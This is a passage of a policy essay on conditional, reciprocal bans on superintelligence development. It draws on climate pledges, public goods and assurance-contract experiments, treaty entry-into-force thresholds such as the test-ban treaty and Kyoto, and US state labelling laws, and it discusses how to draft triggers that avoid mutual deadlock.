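The European Union made only part of its climate pledge conditional. In March 2007 its leaders made a "firm independent commitment" to cut emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. They offered 30% if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU wrote the 20% target into law in 2009 without requiring other countries to act.

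The EU's 30% offer never took effect. The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 produced a list of voluntary pledges instead of the comprehensive treaty the EU had asked for. The American pledge was 17% below 2005 levels, or only about 4% below 1990. The EU had not defined "comparable". Even a treaty would not have raised the target automatically. Under the 2009 emissions trading directive, the European Commission would have had to report on the treaty and then, if it saw fit, propose new legislation.

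By 2010 the Commission estimated that the second step, a 30% cut, would cost €81 billion a year. The recession had lowered its estimate for the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for going to 30% regardless of what other countries did, while Poland and others resisted. So the division inside the EU mattered at least as much as what the United States or China did.

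EU emissions in 2020 were about 31% below 1990, a larger cut than the conditional offer. The pandemic explains part of this, since the cut had been about a quarter in 2019. In 2014 the EU's leaders agreed to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030, and they later raised the target to 55%. Neither target depended on other countries. The condition doesn't seem to have led any other country to join. But Europe still acted because part of its pledge was unconditional, whereas the United States was left with no binding target when Byrd-Hagel's condition wasn't met.

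Australia's 2020 emissions target had three tiers. It promised to cut emissions by 5% from 2000 levels unconditionally, by up to 15% if major developing economies agreed to restrain their emissions substantially and rich countries made comparable commitments, and by 25% under a global deal ambitious enough to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an official advisory body, judged that other countries had done enough to justify going beyond 5%. The government could still keep the 5% target, and did, because nobody, including the Authority, had the power to declare the conditions met against its wishes.

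Pledges under the Paris Agreement often have conditional parts too. Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Nationally Determined Contributions in the Paris Agreement*, analysed 168 pledges and found that most developing countries made some of their action depend on foreign money, technology or training. A donor can satisfy such a condition by paying, while a reciprocity clause requires a rival to give something up. The countries often left the conditions vague, and carrying out every conditional part would cost more than the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised. Most of these pledges run to 2030, so it is too early to count how many conditional parts countries have carried out.

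### Do voters insist on reciprocity?

Politicians who set conditions often say that voters won't accept a sacrifice their competitors avoid. Several survey studies on climate policy suggest that voters are less strict than that. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on cuts by other countries. Respondents were more willing to punish polluting countries through economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

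*How Robust Is Public Support for Unilateral Climate Policy?* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2015) reports survey experiments in the United States and India that found fairly robust support for acting alone. *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) found that other countries' broken promises did little to reduce support in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for superintelligence.

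Other countries' conduct does matter to voters in some settings. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical treaties. Support was higher for treaties with more members, lower costs and a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. Voters who prefer a broad agreement can still want their own government to act if no agreement is reached.

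These results may not carry over to a superintelligence ban, because a country that cuts emissions alone does not endanger its military security. Americans are open to slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But that question did not cover whether they would want to slow down if China continued.

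*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) questions whether free-riding, the wish to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing, explains much of climate politics. It finds that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and whether or not a treaty is in place to deter free-riders. It argues that the main conflict is domestic, between industries and workers who would lose from a policy and those who would gain. Bush's letter fits this account well, since he gave domestic reasons for rejecting domestic limits.

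Their evidence doesn't rule out free-riding, however, because indifference to what others do is partly what a prisoner's dilemma predicts. Countries that free-ride may also take some action at home if local benefits, such as cleaner air, justify it. For someone judging a conditional ban, it matters more that domestic opponents can cite foreign rivals when their real objection is something else. An objection to China's absence should disappear once China joins, but if it really comes from companies that would lose money, they will find another.

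### Signs of a sincere condition

Four things are possible to check from outside.

A conditional offer first needs a trigger that the named state could meet on terms it might accept, and meeting it must remove the objection. Byrd's version, with modest first commitments for China, had some chance of passing this test. Hagel's did not, because he doubted the need for any treaty.

The second is a named negotiator with instructions to get the condition met. This is fairly easy to fake, since a diplomat can attend meetings for years without making an offer. Leaving the talks is stronger evidence of insincerity than attending them is of sincerity.

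Spending on verification is better evidence of a government's intentions. A government that expects to halt one day will need inspectors, monitoring equipment and a way to detect cheating by its rival, all of which take years to prepare. It would have little reason to pay for them if it never expected to halt, although it might want some of the same tools for spying.

The last sign of a conditional offer is a deadline for deciding whether other countries have done enough. Without one, a government can keep saying "not yet" and never have to admit that it is refusing. The deadline only helps if the decision has consequences, and Australia's 2014 review had none.

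A state can also do part of what it promises at once, as the EU did with its initial 20% emissions cut. This does not strictly show that the condition is sincere, but a bluffing state has to give up more.

### Company heads who would pause if others did

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the clearest recent offer from a company in a post on 6 December 2026, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He wrote that neither his company nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances "very low", particularly of keeping such a pause in place for long, but added that "we should try".

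By his own estimate, the condition is unlikely to be met. It also covers more countries than it needs to, since only a few could build a superintelligence soon, and a country that couldn't might still keep a pause from being "truly global". Chinese participation might not remove his objections either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a week earlier, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first would disappear if China stopped. He may have had a one-sided pause in mind, but he doesn't limit the remark to that.

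Other evidence counts in his favour. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even one or two extra years for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, so he has a stated reason to want the time. Anthropic also committed, without waiting for competitors, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which he called the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This is a real contribution to verification, though it would help to check American laboratories but not Chinese ones.

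The company has taken other steps alone. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the company delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks and is trying out a 14-day wait before new models help to build their successors. These steps resemble the EU's first 20%, but on a much smaller scale.

He has set no date for deciding whether China will join. A company can't negotiate for the United States, so he has to be judged as a negotiator by what he asks the government to do. Under his September plan, as the November essay sums it up, Washington would coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In the December post, the outcome he considers realistic depends mostly on pressure, with chip controls and better laboratory security slowing China enough for democracies to move more slowly.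 That may be sound policy, but Beijing could well read it as a plan to preserve an American lead, which would make the pause he says he would accept even less likely.

Amodei's commercial position is also a reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. Slowing everyone down can benefit the leader, and the leader gives up nothing if the condition for slowing down is never met. This doesn't show that he is insincere, but it is a reason to judge him by what his company does.

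Less is known about the position of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the findings in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, he said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing as well. This condition is harder to meet than Amodei's in one respect, because it also covers companies, so a single rival firm could keep it from being met. The phrase "if he knew" implies verification, but the remark as reported includes no means of verification, date or request to a government. On this evidence, it is closer to a statement of attitude than to an offer.

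### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments, by contrast, have negotiators and meetings, but neither has publicly offered to halt if the other does. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit. The two sides did not make clear which incidents they would have to report.

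The US and China were due to meet for the dialogue by November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side had to decide anything by then, and the published terms included no money for verification. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term's use in the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban.

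Trump's talk of beating China suggests that he is not offering to halt if China does. Beijing has sounded more favourable to international rules, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but that proposal does not commit China to halting. A channel for exchanging incident reports could still make a condition easier to meet later, because officials would have less left to set up.

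DoNews reports that Burnham plans to seek a global agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. But his government opposes a domestic ban and has not told other countries what Britain would give up if they agreed.

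## What experiments show about conditional cooperation

A conditional ban works only if other governments respond to an offer of the form "we will if you will". Governments have seldom made such offers on security matters, so there is little historical evidence. Economists have tested the same choice on thousands of people in laboratories, usually students playing for small sums. Most players are willing to cooperate if others do, but cooperation usually breaks down unless something binds them to it.

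### Matching what others give

The standard experiment is the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and privately choose how many to put into a common project. For each token in the project, the experimenter pays every player 0.4 tokens, whoever contributed it. A player who gives g tokens therefore ends the round with:

20 − g + 0.4 × (total given by all four)

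Each token given returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver, so a player who wants the most money gives nothing. If everyone gives 20, each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each ends with 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end with 24 and the fourth with 44. A player who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 8. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the two-country game.

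Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich to plan how much they would give if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Each student also chose an amount to give without knowing what the others would do. A die then picked one player in each group, and the computer applied that player's plan to the average of the other three choices, so any line of the plan could cost the student money. The students played only once, so nobody had a reputation to build.

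Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen entered zero whatever the others gave. Six raised their giving until the others gave about half their tokens, then reduced it. Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did. Only four students matched the others exactly, and the conditional cooperators gave more than the others in only 12% of their entries.

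Later experiments have found much the same mixture. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperators were the largest group, at 62%. Free riding was also frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount whatever others did. In *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, 53% of the 96 participants were conditional cooperators and 21% were free riders.

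### Why cooperation decays

When people play the game for several rounds, contributions usually fall. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter 2009), 140 students submitted plans and also played ten rounds, with new groups each time. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round.

Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations suggest that contributions fall because conditional cooperators only partly match what others give. On average, the students planned to give about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token they expected from the others. If everyone starts at 8 and expects the last round's average to repeat, the next contributions are 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1. The actual decline was slower because people revised their expectations gradually. In the simulations, contributions stayed at about 8 when every player matched the others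 exactly, but fell when every player followed the average plan, even though there were no free riders.

The same thing could happen to reciprocal laws that can be made stricter or looser. If each country sets a slightly looser limit on computing power than it believes its rival has, the limits will weaken with every revision. An outright prohibition is less exposed because a country either has one or does not, although the budget for inspections could still shrink this way.

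Some researchers doubt that players match others' contributions out of a wish to be fair. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell fastest when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could see what others gave. This suggests that many players were confused at first and gradually learned that giving cost them money. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reached the same conclusion from 237 published games.

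Researchers still disagree about whether confusion explains cooperation in these games. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 2.5% to 4% of their players misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of players in one of Wang's two studies answered a different comprehension question wrongly after passing the quiz. Players in that study also gave more when computer players gave more, although a computer cannot benefit from generosity. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang's team did not compare its long quiz with the shorter instructions used in earlier work.

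It is safer for a drafter to assume that much of the matching in the laboratory was confusion. If so, governments will match less, because finance and defence ministries are unlikely to misunderstand their own payoffs for long. Both explanations also predict that voluntary matching will fade. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs support from institutions, such as punishment or communication.

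### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others also pledge. On many crowdfunding sites, for example, donors pay only if the project reaches its target. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. Anyone who works on a dike that never reaches six feet loses 100. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have come forward, nobody risks that loss.

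The promise does not stop free riding. In Tabarrok's example, a townsman who stays at home while others build gets 950, and those who help get 900. The mayor can remove that temptation by building the dike only if everyone joins. Everyone joining is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody joining, because a person who expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to join. The two-country game with conditional bans had the same weakness.

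Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who pledged if the project fails. *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives a simple example of his. Ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800. An organiser asks each of them to pledge $80. The project needs all ten pledges, and if anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to each person who pledged.

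| | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $100 − $80 = $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. A person who expects failure still pledges to get the $5, so expecting failure no longer causes it. If everyone reasons this way, all ten pledge and the organiser never pays a bonus.

The result depends on needing every pledge. If eight of the ten were enough, someone who expected eight others to pledge would stay out and benefit without contributing. The bonus would still reward pledging to a project that was about to fail, so just enough people would probably join, after some argument about who. If the organiser can withhold a benefit, such as the use of a bridge, from outsiders, joining is again the best choice whatever the others do. Safety from a superintelligence can't be withheld in this way,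 since a country that refused to halt would still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

It also helps to know how much people value the project. In Tabarrok's model, each person's valuation is private and equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. With a large group, an organiser who sets the terms to maximise profit gets the project built only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* suggests that such contracts may never raise much money for a similar reason, because organisers can rarely find many people who are certain to value the project above a known minimum.

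### Tests of refund bonuses

In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first laboratory test of the idea, with a bonus proportional to each pledge. Participants responded to the bonus broadly as the theory predicts, with some systematic deviations.

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) built a small crowdfunding site in the laboratory. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each person privately knew its value to them, which ranged from 20 to 100, and the average total for a group was 600. Without bonuses, groups that started slowly usually missed the target by a wide margin. A 20% bonus, payable only on pledges made in the first minute, raised the success rate by more than half compared with no bonus, and people kept pledging after the bonus expired.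 A 10% bonus worked less well. Offering the bonus for the full two minutes also helped, but it produced a last-moment rush in which some groups misjudged the total.

A newer experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), is closer to the position of rival states. It tested the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and an owner can earn more by refusing while the others agree. A country deciding whether to join a ban is also tempted to let others sign first and profit from staying out. In the experiment, owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others agreed. By the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35% higher with the bonus, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

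Other researchers have let players write the condition themselves. In the mechanism of Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, a player submits offers of the form "I will give x if the total reaches y", and the computer finds the largest set of offers whose conditions can all be met together. In the token game above, each of the four could offer 20 tokens on condition that the total reaches 80. If all four do so, each ends with 32. If one refuses, nobody gives anything and each keeps 20, so the refuser no longer earns 44. Reischmann and Oechssler had tested a simpler yes-or-no version in 2018, and groups using it provided more of the public good than groups that could only give unconditionally. The proposal of Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues for interlocking climate laws applies the same idea to parliaments.

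### Games with a shared disaster

In the token game, every contribution does some good. Work on superintelligence may instead do little harm until somebody crosses a line, and then do great harm to everyone. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game of this kind to study climate change. Six students each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, there was a chance, announced in advance, that everybody would lose the money they had kept.

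With a 90% chance of loss, five of ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed. With a 50% chance, one group in ten succeeded, and with a 10% chance none did. The failures at 10% made sense, because a fair share of the target was €20 and a student who paid nothing could expect to lose only €4. At 90%, paying nothing meant an expected loss of €36, yet half the groups still fell short. The students could see each other's payments, but none could make a binding offer, and some apparently held back in the hope that others would cover the gap.

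Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested whether groups cooperate when they do not know how much is needed to prevent a disaster. Groups of ten discussed a target, made non-binding pledges and then contributed. When they knew the amount needed, most groups gave enough. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. But when they knew only a range in which the required amount lay, cooperation collapsed.

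If a group knows it needs 150 units to prevent a disaster and has given 149, the last unit is worth the whole loss avoided. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who contributes it gives up the whole unit but gets only a small part of the benefit, so the group is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

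Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control, or how much computing power that would take. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that governments asked to stay below an uncertain danger threshold will each move closer to it. A conditional ban can give them a known threshold, because its trigger names the states that must act. It cannot reduce uncertainty about the danger, and a government that doubts the danger will not pass the law.

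The content of the offer matters too. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had people with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a public good. Groups cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each member chose its own, as under the Paris Agreement, or when they negotiated a different commitment for each member, as at Kyoto. The uniform commitment did better even without outside enforcement, and enforcement helped it more than it helped the other two. A flat prohibition on superintelligence suits this format well, but limits on computing power encourage separate terms for each country because countries start from very different levels.

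A smaller agreement may draw effort away from a larger one. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes an online game in which 1,401 participants could contribute to a local group or a global one. The local option reduced global cooperation, but larger global rewards restored it. A ban among allies could similarly weaken their effort to bring in China, unless the wider ban offered them clearly greater benefits.

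### How far the results apply to states

The evidence for binding conditions depends most heavily on enforcement by computer. Refund bonuses and conditional offers work in the laboratory because the computer records every pledge, checks the total at no cost and collects the money, so nobody can pledge and then secretly keep their tokens. Countries, however, could pass matching bans and then go on building superintelligence in secret. In the two-country game, a state that cheated this way would score 4 while its rival believed the ban was working, so the prisoner's dilemma would return when states decided whether to obey their laws. A reciprocity clause can settle who goes first, but preventing cheating also requires inspection.

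The decay of voluntary cooperation does not depend on the computer in this way. Contributions fell even though Fischbacher and Gächter told players their group's exact total after every round. Poor verification between states would probably speed up the decline.

The stakes in these experiments were far smaller than those governments face. Students in the two Zurich experiments earned about $21 and $30, including what they would have made by giving nothing. People may be generous with such sums but not with their country's security, so the share of conditional cooperators among students is weak evidence of the share among governments. The games with a shared disaster probably carry over better, because their main result, that cooperation rose with the risk, comes from the payoffs and not from generosity. But the experimenters announced the risk and everybody believed them, while governments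 have to estimate it and disagree about it.

A student in an experiment also decides alone and bears the whole cost, whereas a government faces opponents at home, as in climate policy, and can lose an election after making the offer. A country's willingness to cooperate can therefore change even when nothing abroad has. Experiments with individuals cannot measure this, and even the tests outside the laboratory use private payers. For example, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) includes a pilot field experiment on paying for the environmental benefits of farmland.

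In some ways, states are better placed to cooperate than the students in these experiments. The students were anonymous, and most played with strangers they would not knowingly meet again. The United States and China deal with each other constantly, and each can punish the other in trade or diplomacy. Very few countries could build a superintelligence soon, so a ban might need all of them to join, and an assurance contract that needs every party leaves no room for free riding.

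A refund bonus for states would need a sponsor, such as a group of wealthy countries that promised money or access to technology to any state that had passed a conditional ban by a certain date if the trigger was still unmet. This would reward early movers, as in the 2021 experiment, but it would also attract bluffers. Suppose again that an insincere government gains 1 from looking cooperative and loses 20 if both countries halt, but now also receives a bonus of 1 if the trigger fails. It would pass the law whenever the chance of the trigger being met was below about 9.5%, up from 5%. Bluffing hardly matters in the laboratory, because a person who pledged only for the bonus still has to pay if the project succeeds, but a state could pass the law early and repeal it when the trigger came close to being met.

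## Choosing the named states and the threshold

Whether a conditional ban ever takes effect depends mostly on which states must act to trigger it. The law can name particular states, require a minimum number of any states, or require states that together hold a given share of something measurable, such as computing power. Some laws combine these tests. The choice determines which governments can keep the ban from starting by doing nothing.

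### Who gets a veto

If a law takes effect only once every state on a list has acted, each of those states has a veto. When the law instead requires a certain number of states to act, no single state has a veto unless so many others have refused that all the remaining states are needed.

Suppose a share rule sets the threshold at T per cent, and states holding R per cent have already refused. Any remaining state with a share above 100 − R − T per cent then has a veto. With a threshold of 55 per cent and no refusals, only a state holding more than 45 per cent could block the ban alone. Each refusal lowers this cutoff and can give a veto to a state that did not have one before.

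The chance that every named state joins falls quickly as the list grows. If each state has a 95% chance of joining and decides independently, the chance that all of them join is 90% for a list of two and about 10% for a list of 44. This is only a rough guide, because real governments influence one another. A long list would suit the insincere government in the earlier example, which passed the law whenever its chance of taking effect was below 5%. With 44 states at 93% each, that chance is about 4%.

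### A list of 44: the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after every state listed in an annex has ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). The annex lists the 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

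The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996. By September 2026 it had 179 ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 were missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
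- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The reactor test brought in India, Israel and Pakistan, which negotiators particularly wanted to bind, without singling them out. It also gave Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru a veto over a nuclear treaty. India objected during the talks that the clause was meant to press it into a treaty it had rejected, and it has stayed out since.

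Some of the holdouts are waiting for one another. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and many observers think China is waiting for the United States, where the Senate refused its consent in 1999. Such links can also lead a state to withdraw. Russia withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine.

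The ratifying states hold regular conferences to speed up entry into force, but they have no power to remove a state from the list. A British statute of 1998 that takes effect only when the treaty does is also still not in force. The treaty has been of some use, as no state except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But that restraint rests on voluntary moratoriums, and The Korea Times reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

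A legislature can amend its own list of named states more easily than 44 governments can amend a treaty. A drafter could still make amendment unnecessary by including a procedure for removing a name, such as a vote of both chambers when a named state has plainly stopped working on the technology.

### Kyoto's double threshold

The Kyoto Protocol set two numerical thresholds for entry into force instead of a fixed list of states. It required ratification by at least 55 parties to the 1992 climate convention, including enough developed countries to account for 55% of the developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions threshold was harder to meet than the number of parties. Developing countries had no targets under the protocol, so ratifying placed little burden on them, and Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002.

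| Party | Share of developed countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| All others | 13.8% |

At first no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol, because countries with up to 45% of developed countries' emissions could stay out and the United States had only 36.1%. When President Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, that margin fell to 8.9 points (100 − 36.1 − 55). Russia, with 17.4%, could then block it alone, since the remaining developed countries together had only 46.5%. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of having a veto. Australia, with 2.1%, refused to ratify in June 2002, which cut the margin to 6.8 points. Japan would then have had a veto too if it had not ratified that same week.

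Russia gained large concessions from its position. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin then promised to move faster on Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, which took the total from about 44% to 62%, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

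A double threshold can be met faster than this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from parties with two thirds of world consumption. It took effect in under 16 months. The United States, the largest consumer, wanted the treaty, and nobody had to offer a reluctant government concessions to gain the last few percentage points.

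Under a share rule, one state's participation can substitute for another's. That makes sense for carbon dioxide, because a tonne cut in Poland does as much good as a tonne cut in Ohio, but much less sense for superintelligence if a single laboratory could cause the disaster. The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the largest emitter, and a ban with the same rule could start without the leading developer. Weighting the parties differently, as the points rule of a later digital tax treaty does, changes which states can block entry into force but does not solve this problem.

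### Food labels in New England

Laws in three American states allow a rough comparison of these choices. In 2013 and 2014, Connecticut, Maine and Vermont passed laws requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut's and Maine's laws would take effect only if other states passed similar ones, while Vermont's had a fixed starting date.

Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically-Engineered Food* (2013) could take effect only if four other states enacted a consistent labelling law and one of them bordered Connecticut. The enacting states that were on a list of eight north-eastern states also had to have a combined 2010 census population of more than 20 million. Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* points out that without New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the listed states had only 10,870,768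 people. New Jersey would have brought that to about 19.7 million, still too few. So the law did not require New York or Pennsylvania by name, but it could not take effect unless one of them joined, and neither did.

The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Protect Maine Food Consumers' Right To Know* could take effect only if five contiguous states, including Maine, had labelling laws. Maine borders only one other state, New Hampshire, so the law depended on New Hampshire passing one too, though the text did not say so. New Hampshire's House of Representatives voted down a labelling bill in January 2014, the same month Maine's became law. Maine's law was set to expire if the condition had not been certified as met by 1 January 2018, and it expired without taking effect.

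Before a law passes, its drafter should test the trigger against a map and a table of figures, because it can be hard to tell from the wording which states have a veto in practice.

Vermont's governor signed its law on 8 May 2014, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies sued but failed to get the law suspended. Several then began labelling their products nationwide rather than printing separate packets for a state of about 626,000 people. On 29 July 2016, President Obama signed a federal statute that set a national disclosure standard and barred states from keeping their own. The national rule was weaker because it let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the packet.

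Supporters of Connecticut's law expected the conditional version to spread. *Law Gives Consumers the Right to Know What's in Their Food* (2013), from the governor's office, presented it as "catalyzing other states to take similar action". Opponents seem to have understood the condition better. International Business Times' *‘Army of Lobbyists’ Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* reports that biotechnology lobbyists helped persuade lawmakers to add the condition. The industry's trade association, BIO (2013), described the triggers as an admission that labelling would hurt Connecticut's economy.

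The comparison favours unconditional laws, but it is imperfect. Connecticut and Maine might have passed nothing without a condition. Companies also had to obey Vermont's law to sell food there. A ban on developing superintelligence gives foreign companies no such reason to comply unless it also closes the home market to firms that develop it elsewhere. And companies that disliked Vermont's law could ask Congress for a single national rule, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

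### An open count: the popular vote compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a conditional pledge by American states on presidential elections, sets its threshold as a share of electoral votes and doesn't require any particular state to join. It takes effect when its members hold 270 of the 538 votes. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026), bringing the total to 222 votes from 18 states and the District of Columbia, 48 short of the threshold.

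270 electoral votes is a majority, so members that hold that many decide the election whatever the other states do. Ideally, the states that meet a threshold for superintelligence would likewise be able to prevent the disaster by themselves. Few thresholds based on a count of states would come close to this.

Every member of the compact so far voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, so in practice a political bloc is blocking it, although no state has a formal veto. National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* describes a route through Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61 votes, 13 more than the plan needs. Michigan has 15 and Pennsylvania 19, so the plan would fail if either refused to join.

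### Two laws that wait for each other

The wording of the laws can keep them from starting even when every named state is willing. For example, country A's ban might start when B's is in force, and B's might start when A's is in force. These rules are satisfied if both bans are in force, but also if neither is.

| A's ban | B's ban | Does this fit A's rule? | Does this fit B's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
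| Off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| On | Off | No | No |
| Off | On | No | No |
| On | On | Yes | Yes |

The rules allow both bans to be on or both to be off, and the order of events determines which happens. On the day after both countries have enacted their laws, both bans are off. Each country's certifier finds no ban in force in the other country and certifies nothing, so both bans stay off. A British law that waits until the United States and China each "have in force" an equivalent ban would work if those countries legislated unconditionally. If they copied the British clause, all three bans would stay off.

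One solution is to make the trigger depend on enactment instead of commencement, and to accept a foreign law that is itself conditional:

> Section 1 comes into force 30 days after every named state has enacted an equivalent prohibition that is either in force or waiting only for this Act or for another named state's law.

If A and B both use this wording, the second enactment starts both bans. The last part of the clause matters when the laws name different states. Suppose Britain names only the United States, while the American law names Britain and China. If Britain counted any enacted law, its ban would start as soon as the American law passed, but the American ban would not start until China acted. Under the wording above, the American law would not count until China had acted too.

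The two food-labelling laws avoided this trap because their triggers counted states that "enact" a law or have "adopted" one, but neither law ever had enough states. The popular vote compact also avoids it, since it counts states that have enacted it in substantially the same form.

The other solution is a common start date. Each law could start its ban on 1 January 2028, for example, and end it on 1 February if any named state's ban is not in force by then. The table is the same, but the countries begin in its bottom row, where both bans are in force and each country keeps its own. A country would risk halting alone for one month. If even that is too much, each ban could instead start only if the other states have enacted theirs by a fixed day in December. The compact similarly governs a presidential election only if its members hold 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year.

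Computer scientists have studied the same circular problem. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. He showed that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but a single altered character breaks the arrangement. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described a more robust method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If it ran its opponent instead, it could loop forever, because the opponent might be running it in turn.

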